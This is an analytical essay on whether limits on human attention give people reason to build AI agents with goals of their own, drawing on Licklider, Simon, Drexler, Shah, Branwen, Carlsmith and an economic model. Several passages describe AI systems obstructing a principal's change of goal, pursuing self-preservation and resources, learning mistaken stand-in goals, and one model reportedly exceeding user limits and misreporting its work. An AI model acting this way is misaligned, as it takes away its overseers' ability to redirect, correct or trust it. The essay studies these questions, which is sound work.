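# Human goal-setting and attention as a limit on AI systems that take their goals from people

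## Where the division between human goals and machine work comes from

When people use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, a person usually sets a goal, the machine does some or all of the work towards it, and the person looks at the result and chooses what to do next. Writers on computing described this arrangement around 1960, when the machine's share of the work was mostly calculating and plotting. As that share grows, the person may come to limit how fast the work gets done, because people have only so many hours to set goals, answer questions and check results. Writers about AI disagree over whether this will happen, and over whether it would be a reason to build AI systems that pursue their own goals.

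A *principal*, a term from law and economics, is the person or organisation for whom an AI system works. An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, which someone else may have set. A program that books a trip by searching for flights, comparing them and paying for one is an agent, even though the traveller picked the destination. An AI *service* is a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time, as when a program translates a document and stops. The trip-booking program is also a service, because its job has fixed limits. The disagreement is mostly about agents that have no such limits.

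### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) thought that people and computers could become almost as interdependent as the fig tree and the only insect that pollinates it, though they had not yet done so. The insect's larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary, so neither species can do without the other. In past machines, as he saw it, the human operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, while the machine extended his arm or his eye. Some of the large computer-centred control systems of the 1950s had reversed these roles. Their designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, so the people who remained did whatever had proved infeasible to automate and were "there more to help than to be helped".

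In the partnership he wanted instead, people would set the goals and supply the motivation, "of course, at least in the early years". They would also form the hypotheses, ask the questions, fix the criteria and judge what the machine produced. People would handle situations so improbable that nobody had programmed for them, which matter because the chances of many unlikely events can add up to a probability too large to neglect. The machine would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the clerical work that fills the time between decisions.

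The division between human goals and machine work was never entirely clear. Licklider would have the machine make "elementary evaluations" of proposed courses of action when there was enough information for a formal statistical analysis. He also wanted it to help work out what the problem was, and quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that the hard part is finding the question. He expected the human and machine contributions to blend. For example, if a person and a computer both find relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests the course the person already favoured, it is difficult to say afterwards who decided what.

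He also thought computers would have to take instructions the way people do. Programmers of the time told a computer every step and the order of the steps, whereas people tell one another what they want and give a criterion for judging when the job is done. He saw two ways to make computers work like this. Some researchers were writing problem-solving programs that would find their own procedures for a stated goal, though so far they had only demonstrated the idea in principle. The simpler way, which he thought researchers had neglected, was to let a person string together ready-made routines by calling them by name. In hindsight, the problem-solving programs look a little like today's agents and the ready-made routines a little like services, and in both approaches the goal comes from a person.

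Licklider believed the partnership would be worthwhile because of a study of his own working time. He had found no comparable time-and-motion study of scientific or technical thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did in the hours he regarded as work. Record-keeping soon became his main activity, so he cut back the detail. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking for information, calculating, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot them. He once had to compare six experimental measurements of how the intelligibility of speech depends on the ratio of speech to noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio in the same way. He needed several hours to make the data comparable before he could see the answer, which then took a few seconds.

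The 85 per cent figure comes from one man observing himself and keeping records he knew were incomplete, so it is not an estimate for anyone else. He hoped he was not typical and feared he was. The figure includes the hours he spent instructing his assistant, so some of the work he wanted to be rid of was itself giving directions. He also noticed that clerical feasibility had determined, "to an embarrassingly great extent", what he chose to attempt. Machines that reduced the clerical effort would therefore speed up the old projects and also make new ones feasible, and somebody would have to choose among them.

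Licklider did not expect the arrangement to last forever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human. He mentioned a program that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, and with similar errors. A study group on the future needs of the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". *Licklider 1960* (2023), a later set of notes on the paper, likewise concludes that the period in which computers augment people may be a temporary stage on the way to full automation, yet still last long enough to deserve thought.

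He conceded that machines would overtake people at "cerebration", that is, thinking, in the distant future. He did not discuss whether people would still set the goals after that. He hedged with the words "at least in the early years", but gave no argument either way.

### Simon on scarce attention

In 1960, computer time was scarce. Licklider wrote that a large computer was "too fast and too costly" for one person to think with in real time, and he proposed dividing its time among many users. By 1971, designers' concern had begun to shift from the scarcity of computer time to the scarcity of human attention.

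Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) argues that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon compared this to his neighbourhood, where lettuce became scarce as rabbits multiplied after his neighbours bought a male and a female. In extracts quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he also argues that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

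Organisations overlook the limits of human attention when they buy equipment. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind during busy periods in world affairs. The ministry replaced them with line printers with much greater capacity. Apparently no one asked whether the people who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could cope with the larger volume.

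From this Simon derived a test that applies unchanged to AI systems. A new computer or office reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more of the information that others used to receive than it puts out. *Information and Attention* quotes the two ways he thought a system could do this, by receiving and storing material that other people would otherwise have to take in, or by condensing its input into something that takes fewer hours to absorb. He thought the crucial question was how much a system would allow people not to see, and that designers, who usually begin with what it will supply, had it backwards. By this standard, an AI system that does a month of analysis overnight and delivers four hundred pages for approval may leave its principal with less time than before, however good the pages are.

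The political scientist Karl Deutsch, a discussant at Simon's talk, thought attention involved more than this. In Caulfield's summary of his view, a person who attends to something has to recognise it, keep track of it, interpret it, decide on a response, carry it out, and learn from what happens. Deutsch also wanted some redundancy in how an organisation handles information, so that no single bottleneck could eliminate something relevant. Both points are reasons not to expect too much from filters. A good filter helps with recognising and perhaps with interpreting, but the person still has to decide how to respond, and now also has to worry about what the filter removed.

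Martin Shubik, the other discussant, pointed out that more detail can also leave people less in control. He said it is easy to swindle an unwary stockholder by supplying financial details and footnotes that the stockholder does not understand. A principal who receives a complete log of an AI system's actions may be in a similar position.

Simon wrote about the information people receive and did not claim that their capacity to give goals would run short. Extending his argument to goals requires the further premise that directing work draws on the same limited hours as reading about it. This is plausible, since choosing a next step usually means finding out how the last one went. But scarce attention alone does not determine what kind of machine to build. It could be a reason for better summaries, fewer projects, or machines that need less instruction.

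### Drexler's services

By the 2010s many people who worried about advanced AI pictured it as one very capable agent. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined the dangers in detail. The system these writers had in mind is called an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent. It can do or learn anything, improves itself, and acts in the world to pursue some overall goal.

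In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler thought this picture was wrong about how AI develops, and he proposed a model he called comprehensive AI services in place of the single agent. The technical report, written for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, grew out of documents he had shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers.

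He defines a service as a task that a system does for a client, which may be a person or another program. His standard example is translation, where the system takes in text, returns the translated text, and is then finished. A translation system might draw on deeper knowledge of philosophy, history and chemistry than any human translator has, and still only translate. When developers optimise such a system for quality and efficiency, they favour using its computation only on the text in hand. The system counts as a service because its results, resources and time are limited, regardless of how intelligent it is.

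Drexler gets from narrow AI services, such as translation or spacecraft design, to general ability by treating AI development as another kind of work. If advances in AI let machines incrementally take over every task that people do, machines can also take over the tasks that make up AI research and development. A group of services that together design, build, test and upgrade AI systems is in effect a service that produces new services. When someone wants something done and no service exists for it, the development services interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest ways of meeting it, build and test a system, then monitor it in use and revise it. If they can do this for any task, the collection of services is comprehensive.

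In Drexler's account, no single AI service has to be able to do everything or rewrite itself. Stable systems build other stable systems, which people can test before release. He defines general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which the whole pool of services can have even if no single service does. People are needed because somebody has to want the new service. Developing it requires an understanding of what it is for, and that understanding comes from human requests, preferences that the developing system infers, and feedback on earlier versions.

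The twelfth section of the work carries the title "AGI agents offer no compelling value". It answers two reasons for thinking that such agents are more or less unavoidable. According to one of them, AI that improves itself will turn into an agent along the way. Drexler replies that AI improves through research and development, which is a loose collection of different technical tasks, and that no single self-transforming system has a natural part in it. The other reason is that general agents would be too useful for anyone to resist. Here his reply has more steps:

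- People value an AI system for what it does, whether that is driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem, and these are all services.
- No particular service calls for every competence that an AI system might have.
- Meeting the demand for new services does call for a general ability to extend the range of competences, and the development services provide it.
- So whatever a self-modifying general agent could do for a client, the services could do too, and the client has no practical reason to take on something harder to build and more dangerous.

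He adds that services are easier to control. An AGI agent develops new abilities inside the same opaque system that pursues goals in the world. When the parts are separate, people can test one alone, limit its information and computing power, or have rival systems look for faults in its proposals. He also expected the agent to need conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services would grow out of how engineers already worked.

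Part of this argument is true by definition. Drexler intends the "comprehensive" in his model to match the "general" in artificial general intelligence, so in his view anyone who proposes that an agent could provide something beyond the services has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as infeasible. If we accept the model, agents can't produce any result that services can't, but the two may still require different amounts of the client's time, money and effort. Drexler himself says that a service's quality matters, but so does how easy it is to get, "in terms of time, cost, and human effort". If commissioning one service after another takes up much of the client's day, and an agent that found its own work would free that time, the agent has an advantage even if the services are equally capable. The argument from human attention is based on this advantage. Drexler's answer,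 in outline, is that a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options, so planning services would do much of the directing and people would still make the choices. He also recognizes the limit on attention in an example from biomedical research, where he proposes AI models of human concerns as a way to "focus scarce human attention".

In the title of that section, Drexler calls general-purpose agents that modify themselves uncompelling, but he does not object to agents as such. He treats them as products, since a comprehensive set of services includes the service of building stable agents for particular tasks, and he expects people to want AI systems that plan and act in the world. He counts self-driving cars as agents because each one plans and acts by itself, although the learning takes place centrally, from the pooled experience of the fleet. He considers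 even general-purpose agent services "surely useful", as long as they are offered alongside other services.

Drexler also accepts that somebody could build a dangerous agent. Services that can build anything can build an AGI agent with the wrong goals, so they make one easier to build, and because so many people want to see AGI realised, he thought it would probably come about "unless actively prevented". He finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that services coupled together might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended. He considers one case particularly difficult, in which people deliberately build adaptive agents to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. This case fits poorly with his thesis, because a program that makes money without further instruction has obvious practical appeal to its owners, partly because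 it no longer needs their attention.

So the dispute is more about incentives than about what people could build. If people must supply every goal, does their attention limit what AI systems can do for them? If so, do agents with their own goals gain a value that services lack?

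## Goals given to a system, goals delegated to it and goals of its own

"Autonomous" can mean able to work without help or having goals of one's own, and an argument about AI can easily slide from one sense to the other. A delivery drone that chooses its route, flies round a storm and lands to recharge without asking anyone is autonomous in the first sense, though it goes only where its operator sends it. A patient who cannot get out of bed is autonomous in the second sense, because he has his own goals and can refuse an operation, even though he depends on nurses for nearly everything.

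In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995) called the two properties executive autonomy and motivational autonomy. A system has executive autonomy if it decides how to reach a goal, and motivational autonomy if the goal is its own. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) describes autonomy as being from someone in particular, over a particular goal and in a particular context. The drone is therefore autonomous from its operator over the route but not over the destination. According to the paper *Autonomy*, the AI researcher Luc Steels instead required an autonomous system to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates, and he counted most robots as merely automatic. By that standard, a drone that learned better routes as it flew would seem to be autonomous, even if its operator still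 picked every destination.

In its basic form, the argument from human attention supports executive autonomy, because the operator saves time when the drone needs no steering. The case for agents with their own ends depends on the separate question of whether the operator would save any more time if the drone also picked its own destinations.

### Five kinds of goal

A *bounded task* is a job that a service does within fixed limits, such as translating a contract by Friday. It is a given end because the principal sets it and can call it off, and the service has nothing left to pursue once the translation is done. A long project can consist entirely of bounded tasks. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) imagines one system that spends an hour making a plan and another that spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for the steps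 after it. Neither system works towards anything beyond its hour, but the project could still go on for months, and a person could step in at every handover.

To finish the contract, the translation system may have to find out what a Portuguese legal term means. This is a *subgoal*, which the system derives because it serves the main goal, even if nobody mentioned it. Castelfranchi holds that the value of a means comes from the value of its end, so if the client cancels the translation, the system has no reason to go on looking up the term. Setting subgoals like this is ordinary planning rather than a sign of independence. A subgoal that persisted after the task ended would be different, and Castelfranchi does list mechanisms that turn means into ends among the ways a learner acquires new final goals, much as someone who began saving for a house may end up saving for its own sake.

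"Maximise shareholder value" is a *delegated standing goal*. The principal gives it once, and the system keeps working out what it requires, which may be a cheaper supplier this month and a new product next year. The principal will not have specifically requested most of what the system does. The goal still belongs to the principal as long as the principal can replace or withdraw it.

A system can also hold a goal only because its principal holds it, and here I-want-what-you-want has an exact definition. Castelfranchi calls it goal adoption. In a slightly tidied version of his notation, where *x* adopts *y*'s goal *p*:

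Goal-Adopt(*x*, *y*, *p*) = R-Goal(*x*, *p*, Bel(*x*, Goal(*y*, *p*)))

R-Goal stands for a relativised goal, which lasts only as long as some condition holds. The condition here is *x*'s belief that *y* has the goal *p*, so *x* keeps the goal "since and until it is the goal of Y". A *borrowed goal* of this kind depends on the borrower's beliefs about the principal, and those beliefs may be wrong or out of date.

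An *own end* is a goal that a system pursues whether or not a principal still wants it pursued. The goal can come from outside the system. People's hunger is their own, even though evolution gave it to them. Likewise, if a programmer gives a system a fixed aim and leaves no way to change it, the system has an own end, even though the programmer chose the aim. Shah correctly notes that even a goal-directed agent's goal has to come from people, but that does not determine whether people can take the goal back.

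We can tell these kinds of goals apart by asking who can change the goal and what the system does when the principal changes their mind. It helps to distinguish changes of mind that the principal communicates from those the principal keeps private.

| Kind of goal | Who can change it | If the principal privately changes their mind | If the principal withdraws the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | The principal | The system continues until the task or its limits run out | It stops |
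| Subgoal | The system, as its plan changes; the principal, by changing the main goal | The system continues, as long as the main goal stands | It drops the subgoal along with the main goal |
| Delegated standing goal | The principal | The system continues indefinitely | It stops or takes up the new goal |
| Borrowed goal | The principal, just by wanting something else | The system changes course once it detects the change | It changes course |
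| Own end | Nobody, short of rebuilding or overpowering the system | The system continues | It continues, and may act to prevent the change |

### A thermostat, a lawyer and a shop

Whether a system has a goal of its own depends on what it does after its principal withdraws the goal through the channel provided for it. The words "whether or not a principal still wants it" should be read in this sense, because on a looser reading every simple device would have goals of its own. If a thermostat's owner decides that 20 degrees is too warm but leaves the dial alone, the heating stays at 20. But anyone who can reach the dial can change the goal, and the thermostat switches to the new setting at once.

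The thermostat would fail even this stricter test if its dial jammed, and I think we should accept that result. The jammed setting is an own end in the sense defined here, but it is harmless because the thermostat can do nothing to protect it and the owner can unplug the device. An own end requires no will or consciousness, and how much it matters depends on what the system can do.

An agent with ends of its own can serve someone else's goal on terms that suit it. A lawyer with a standing brief to defend a company's patents has far more executive autonomy than a thermostat, since she picks the arguments, decides which rivals to write to and may go months without instructions. She stops defending the patents if the company drops the brief. She took the brief for ends of her own, such as income and reputation. Castelfranchi makes the same point with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who provide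 our dinner out of regard for their own interest.

The test therefore applies to one goal at a time. The same lawyer may treat her client's goal as borrowed and her career as an end of her own. She may also refuse an instruction to hide evidence without making the patents her own end, because declining to start something is different from carrying on after the client has called it off. If she kept suing after the client had settled, because she had come to care about the cause, the patents would have become her own end.

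Suppose an owner tells an AI system once to run a shop at a profit, then leaves it to order stock, set prices and negotiate the lease. (A company with no human chief executive would be the same case on a larger scale.) A year later, the owner decides she would rather have a community café that breaks even, and tells the system. If it starts planning the café, profit was a delegated standing goal. If it obstructs the change because cafés make less money, profit has become one of the system's own goals. Her original instruction was the same in both cases, so the wording of a goal does not determine which kind it is.

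A standing goal, such as making profit, is closer to a goal of the system's own than a bounded task is, because a system that pursues it literally and without limit has a reason to prevent anyone from giving it another goal. Drexler links such behaviour, along with self-preservation and acquiring resources, to final goals that have indefinite scope and concern the indefinite future. A system whose task ends on Friday gains little by securing its position for next year, although a capable one could still do a lot of damage before the task ends.

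Shah suggests that people could set goals in plain language without this result if the system interpreted commands with common sense, as a person would. Such a system would not stop anyone from setting a new goal, even though the new goal would prevent it from achieving the current one. For example, a human manager told to run a shop at a profit understands that the owner may change her mind, even if she never says so.

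Even if the system complies completely, the shop's owner may not notice a year of decisions she would have disliked, because she gave it a standing goal so that she could stop thinking about the shop. She can change the goal at any time, but she has to spend time on the shop to find out that she wants to.

### An assistant whose goal follows its user's

An assistant that does whatever it predicts its user would want might seem to avoid this problem. It could rely on an approval model, a model trained to predict what a person would approve or disapprove of. For example, if the user plans to move to Lisbon, the assistant looks for flats there. If she then decides to stay where she is, it stops looking.

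In the discussion of the preceding essay in his series, Shah suggested that such an assistant was really directed at whatever its user wanted, not at finding a flat in Lisbon. To him, this feels distinctly less goal-directed than a system with a fixed aim. He allowed that "goal-directed" might be the wrong word. The property he cared about might be pursuing a goal whose definition does not refer to anyone else's goal.

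In the discussion under the later essay, Shah distinguished systems by their utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. He thought a system is clearly goal-directed if it maximises a known utility function, and not goal-directed if it maximises no simple function. He placed a third kind of system between these two, one that maximises a function it is uncertain about and learns about that function from people. His example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries to give a person what they want while working out what that is from their behaviour. He left this case undecided because a goal drives the system's actions, but "that goal comes from another agent".

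As long as the user's wishes stay the same, a system with a borrowed goal and a system with a fixed one may behave alike. If the user wants to win a bidding war for a flat, either system will research the rival bidders, conceal her top price and keep bidding. Either may also seek more money for the bid if she would want it. The seller and the other bidders can't tell which kind of system they are dealing with, and a borrowed goal gives them no protection. The two systems differ in how they treat the user, mainly when she changes her mind or tries to switch them off.

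The questions a system asks can be an earlier sign of whether its goal is borrowed or fixed. An assistant that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to ask before it does something new, such as taking out a loan in her name, whereas a system with a fixed aim needs to ask only about facts. But each question takes some of the user's direction time, so the caution that makes a borrowed goal safer also uses up attention she hoped to save.

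Steven Byrnes, replying to Shah, doubted that the two kinds differ fundamentally. A system whose goal is for its overseer to achieve her goals will study what food she likes and how she responds to different experiences, just as a system whose goal is to raise a racing car's top speed will study how the engine responds to different fuels. Both gather information that serves their goal. He still thought there was a very important practical difference, because helping the overseer does not seem to produce the troublesome subgoals, and Shah basically agreed.

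Byrnes's comparison shows that the assistant does have a fixed top-level aim, which is that the user gets what she wants. It still passes the test because if she tells it to stop helping her, stopping is what she wants. So I think Shah's distinction holds despite the objection, but as a claim about who can redirect the system. It doesn't show that the system plans less or pursues its current aim less hard.

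It also depends on the assistant continuing to track the user. If developers train a system on records of what she did while she wanted to live in Lisbon, and then stop the training, the system may well go on looking for flats after she has moved in, because the goal it got from her no longer changes when hers does. Byrnes raised a related worry, that the system might learn a stand-in for "the human gets what they want" that matches it in training but not in unfamiliar situations. Shah found this reasonable, and thought it quite likely that a system would infer preferences from behaviour inaccurately, in which case it would learn some other goal, possibly with catastrophic results. Its developers would then have accidentally given it a goal of its own, and its good behaviour up to that point would be weak evidence that they had not.

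Some people might want a system that does not follow its user's every change of mind. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, argued that real people could become corrupted, or fail in some other way, before they had the chance to defer to a wiser version of themselves. He thought the only way to recover from this was to build an AI whose final goal is to defer to idealised humans. Shah agreed that such a system could solve the problem and that it was unclear whether the alternatives could. By the test used here, this goal would be an own end, since the system would keep it even if its actual principal objected. But the case for it comes from distrust of the principal's judgement, and would be just as strong if the principal had unlimited time.

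## The argument that agents are valuable because they save human attention

The argument that scarce human attention gives people a reason to build agents with ends of their own has four premises:

1. Human attention is scarce and costly.
2. As AI systems take over the execution of work, setting goals, checking progress and choosing next steps become the largest remaining cost.
3. An agent that does these things itself removes that cost.
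4. Nothing that lacks ends of its own removes the cost as well.

If all four premises are true, people will want such agents and somebody will probably build them. The writers who come closest to making this argument mostly defend premises 2 and 3. By "agent" they usually mean a system that acts without supervision, regardless of who chose its goal. The conclusion is about agents that choose their own goals, so it depends heavily on premise 4.

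### The cost of keeping a person involved

Gwern Branwen makes an economic case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2018). He was replying to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a *tool AI* calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows a person the result. An agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could keep calculating and acting separate in nearly all software, so people could have the intelligence without the independent action.

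Branwen doubts that buyers will accept this, because a person who approves every action slows the whole process down. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, the program can never run more than twice as fast while she stays. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing her, even if her replacement is worse in some respects. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also finds it plausible that slower humans will become a growing "drag" on what AI systems can do, and that this will push people towards full automation.

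Overseers can also be hard to find. Branwen describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. He saw signs that operational pressure was leading the remaining overseers to approve decisions without scrutinizing them.

A person may even make the result worse. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the program and picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people's contribution shrank largely to preparing opening moves. The players gave up choosing the moves, but neither they nor the program had to choose the goal, because the rules of chess define winning.

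Few people would dispute premise 1 after reading Simon, but automation also gives people time back. Suppose a manager spends 36 hours a week doing the work and four deciding what to do. If AI takes over the work, she has up to 40 hours for deciding, ten times as many. Her attention limits her only if the machines can carry out more than ten times as many projects as she could, or if she would rather spend the hours on something else. Both could easily happen, but automating the work does not by itself make her attention a bottleneck.

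Under Premise 2, human direction is something to minimize. Drexler argues that in design work human oversight is "not an impediment, but a source of value". In his account of AI-assisted engineering, a client describes what she wants in ordinary language and sketches. The system turns her description into a technical specification, generates and simulates candidate designs, scores them, and explains its proposals to her. Oversight is meant to get people what they want, so finding out what they want is part of the design work. For example, a woman who spends an evening choosing between a larger kitchen and a garden is deciding what house she wants. A builder who made that choice for her would save her time but might build the wrong house.

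This objection applies to only some of the demands on people's attention. The same woman may also have to approve the purchase of every door handle and read a weekly progress report, and she would happily give up both. Most of Branwen's examples are of this sort, such as a person who wants an old photograph without having to search for it, or a traveller who wants to arrive without driving. Drexler's point is strongest when people discover what they want by looking at the options, and weakest in areas such as missile defence and high-frequency trading, where he expects people to hand control to AI because a slow response loses. He also admits that oversight doesn't guarantee a good result, since a system can give people what they think they want and still harm them, as some foods stimulate the appetite regardless of health.

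So premise 2 is true of only some work. The share of the time spent directing agents that people would pay to avoid depends on how they divide that time between working out what they want and supervising.

### What an agent saves and what it costs later

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks the main reason to expect agents is that they are useful. He focuses on *agentic planning*, which means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. This ability is especially valuable in complex and new situations that leave little room for trial and error. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election are all like this, as are many of the smaller jobs within them, such as gathering information and dealing with the people involved. If an AI system can't plan in this way, someone else has to do those jobs.

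He is cautious about how far this goes. In his view, people have often been wrong when predicting that an AI system will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of what is going on around them that one might have expected them to need.

Wei Dai put the case for efficiency more strongly in the discussion under Shah's essay. He said goal-directed agents provide economic efficiency "for free", whereas any alternative has to solve both efficiency and safety. He added that competition might push the alternatives to become goal-directed agents anyway. Shah mostly agreed that this was an advantage, but replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient for that reason, so a safer alternative has a lower standard to meet. He accepted that people might still build the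 dangerous system because they underestimated the danger or were racing one another, but he hoped evidence would persuade them.

Shah's reply also applies to damage much smaller than a catastrophe. An agent that works unattended saves its principal direction time, but she may later need more review time to find out what it did, and more time again to repair any harm. Measured in hours, she comes out ahead only if

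*D* > *R* + *pL*

where *D* is the direction time saved, *R* is the extra review time, *p* is the chance of serious damage and *L* is the number of hours it would take to put right. Suppose an agent saves ten hours a week and adds six hours of review. That looks like a gain of four hours. If there is also a one per cent chance each week of damage that takes 500 hours to repair, the expected cost is another five hours, and she loses an hour a week on average. She might still want the agent, since she may underestimate *p*, and the damage may fall on other people.

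Branwen's own example of high-frequency trading shows how the time saved by automation is connected to the losses it can cause. Trading firms cannot keep many people in the loop, and he thinks this makes the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital less surprising, because when a fast program goes wrong, people struggle to understand the problem and step in before the losses mount. Removing people from the loop saves the firm time on ordinary days, but it also removes those who would have limited its losses when the program failed.

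In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set and explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. An agent like this asks fewer questions, but its user can't rely on its reports and has to check more of its work.

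Premise 3 is therefore too strong as stated, because an agent reduces the time people spend directing work but adds review time and risk. This trade can be good when results are easy to check and mistakes do little harm, and bad when either condition fails.

### An economic model of autonomous AI

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) calculates what autonomy adds when human time is scarce. In its model, each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge, *z*, between 0 and 1. Work consists of production opportunities, such as drafting a contract or handling a customer's complaint. Each opportunity contains a problem whose difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a person's knowledge exceeds the difficulty, they solve the problem and produce one unit of output. Otherwise they produce nothing. So *z* is also the share of problems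 that a person can solve alone.

People can work alone or join a firm in which several workers take on the opportunities and a more knowledgeable "solver" helps them when they get stuck. Each request for help uses a fraction *h* of the solver's time, whether or not she knows the answer. Workers get stuck on a share 1 − *z* of their problems, so one solver has time for

*n*(*z*) = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

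workers. If *h* is one half and the workers can solve half of their problems, she can help four of them. If she can solve 90 per cent of all problems, the five people together produce 3.6 units, compared with 2.9 if each worked alone. The firm does better because the expert spends her time only on problems that have defeated someone else.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge and each use one unit of computing power. They compare two cases. *Autonomous* agents can work alone, work under a human solver, or advise human workers, just as a person with the same knowledge could. *Non-autonomous* agents can only advise. In both cases, computing power is so abundant that there are more AI agents than people have time to work with.

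The difference in output comes from the agents left without a human to advise. Autonomous agents can still take on opportunities alone and produce something, while the computing power of agents that can only advise sits idle. Total output is therefore always higher with autonomous AI.

Autonomy also changes who gains. Advisory AI helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it solves problems they can't and doesn't compete for their work. Idle computing power also drives its price down to zero. Autonomous AI competes with these people for work, but it gives the most knowledgeable people a large supply of inexpensive workers who need expert help. The table gives incomes calculated from the model's equations, assuming that knowledge is spread evenly across the population, a request for help takes half a unit of time, and the AI can solve half of all problems.

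| Person | No AI | AI that only advises | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can solve no problems alone | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Can solve 90 per cent of problems alone | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.60 |

If the autonomous AI is capable enough, the least knowledgeable people also earn more than they would without AI, because it can help them with hard problems, but they do even better when AI can only advise. People whose knowledge equals the AI's always lose from autonomous AI, since it is a perfect substitute for them. Everything that AI agents produce by working alone goes to whoever owns the computing power.

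Ide and Talamàs think their model could explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. In a customer support centre, an AI assistant that suggested replies helped less skilled staff greatly and experienced staff hardly at all, as the model predicts for AI that only advises. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell and those for executives rose, which fits the model's prediction for autonomous AI of modest ability. But other things changed in the same period, so the advertisements are weak evidence for the model.

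The model gives premises 1 and 3 some support, though its assumptions favour autonomy. In the model, an AI worker either solves a problem or asks for help, and it never mistakes a failure for a success. The only loss from a failure is the missing output. Nobody spends time reviewing finished work or repairing damage, so the inequality above reduces to *D* > 0.

Ide and Talamàs also assume that there are more opportunities than people and AI agents together can pursue. Workers, human or artificial, pursue these opportunities but do not generate them, and Ide and Talamàs do not specify where they come from. Premise 2, by contrast, includes the attention needed to decide what to pursue. If a person had to find every opportunity herself, autonomous agents would also sit idle once she ran out of time. The extra output in the model comes entirely from agents carrying out work that somebody else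 has found worth doing.

### Whether the agent needs ends of its own

The same is true of the examples Branwen uses to argue that autonomous agents are "what we and the free market want". People want a program that makes money for them, a drone that kills the target it has found, or a car that takes them to their destination. In each case, the user has chosen the goal and wants the system to handle the steps, which requires only executive autonomy.

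An agent given a standing goal, such as running a shop at a profit, can relieve people of both setting goals and carrying them out almost as fully as an agent with ends of its own. If the agent pursued profit as its own end, the shop's owner would save only the few minutes it takes to give the instruction. She would also lose the ability to withdraw the instruction, which takes none of her time unless she uses it.

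An agent with its own goals would also spare her the questions that a system that takes its goal from her may ask about what she wants, but only because her answers wouldn't change the agent's goals. If she wants the shop to serve her purposes, she still has to check whether it does, and she can't correct the agent by telling it to do something else. A model of her preferences could also answer some of the questions for her while still letting her set the goal.

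Branwen also offers a general proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can match a tool by only giving advice, and it can also act when acting helps. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile. He also thinks agency makes systems more intelligent, because a system learns more efficiently when it chooses which data to learn from or how long to work on a problem. Similarly, a medical trial that can stop early may need only a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial needs. Neither argument requires the system to have chosen its own goal.

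One version of the proof favours systems that take their goals from people. If a system accepts whatever goal its principal sets, she can tell it to find and pursue worthwhile projects, and she can stop it later. It can therefore do for her whatever an equally capable agent with its own goals would do, as well as things that agent would refuse to do. The exception is the case Wei Dai raised, in which people have reason to distrust their own later judgement.

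Shah expected economic efficiency to make advanced AI goal-directed by default, but did not think this was inevitable. People build AI to help them achieve their goals, so it seems natural for the AI to have goals too. He pointed out that this shows only that the person and the AI together should be goal-directed, and that the AI could still take its tasks from the person one day at a time. If the AI were much more intelligent than the person, he thought it would probably be best for the person to delegate most or all decisions to it, and the AI might then look mostly goal-directed. Even then, the person has not necessarily given up the right to take those decisions back.

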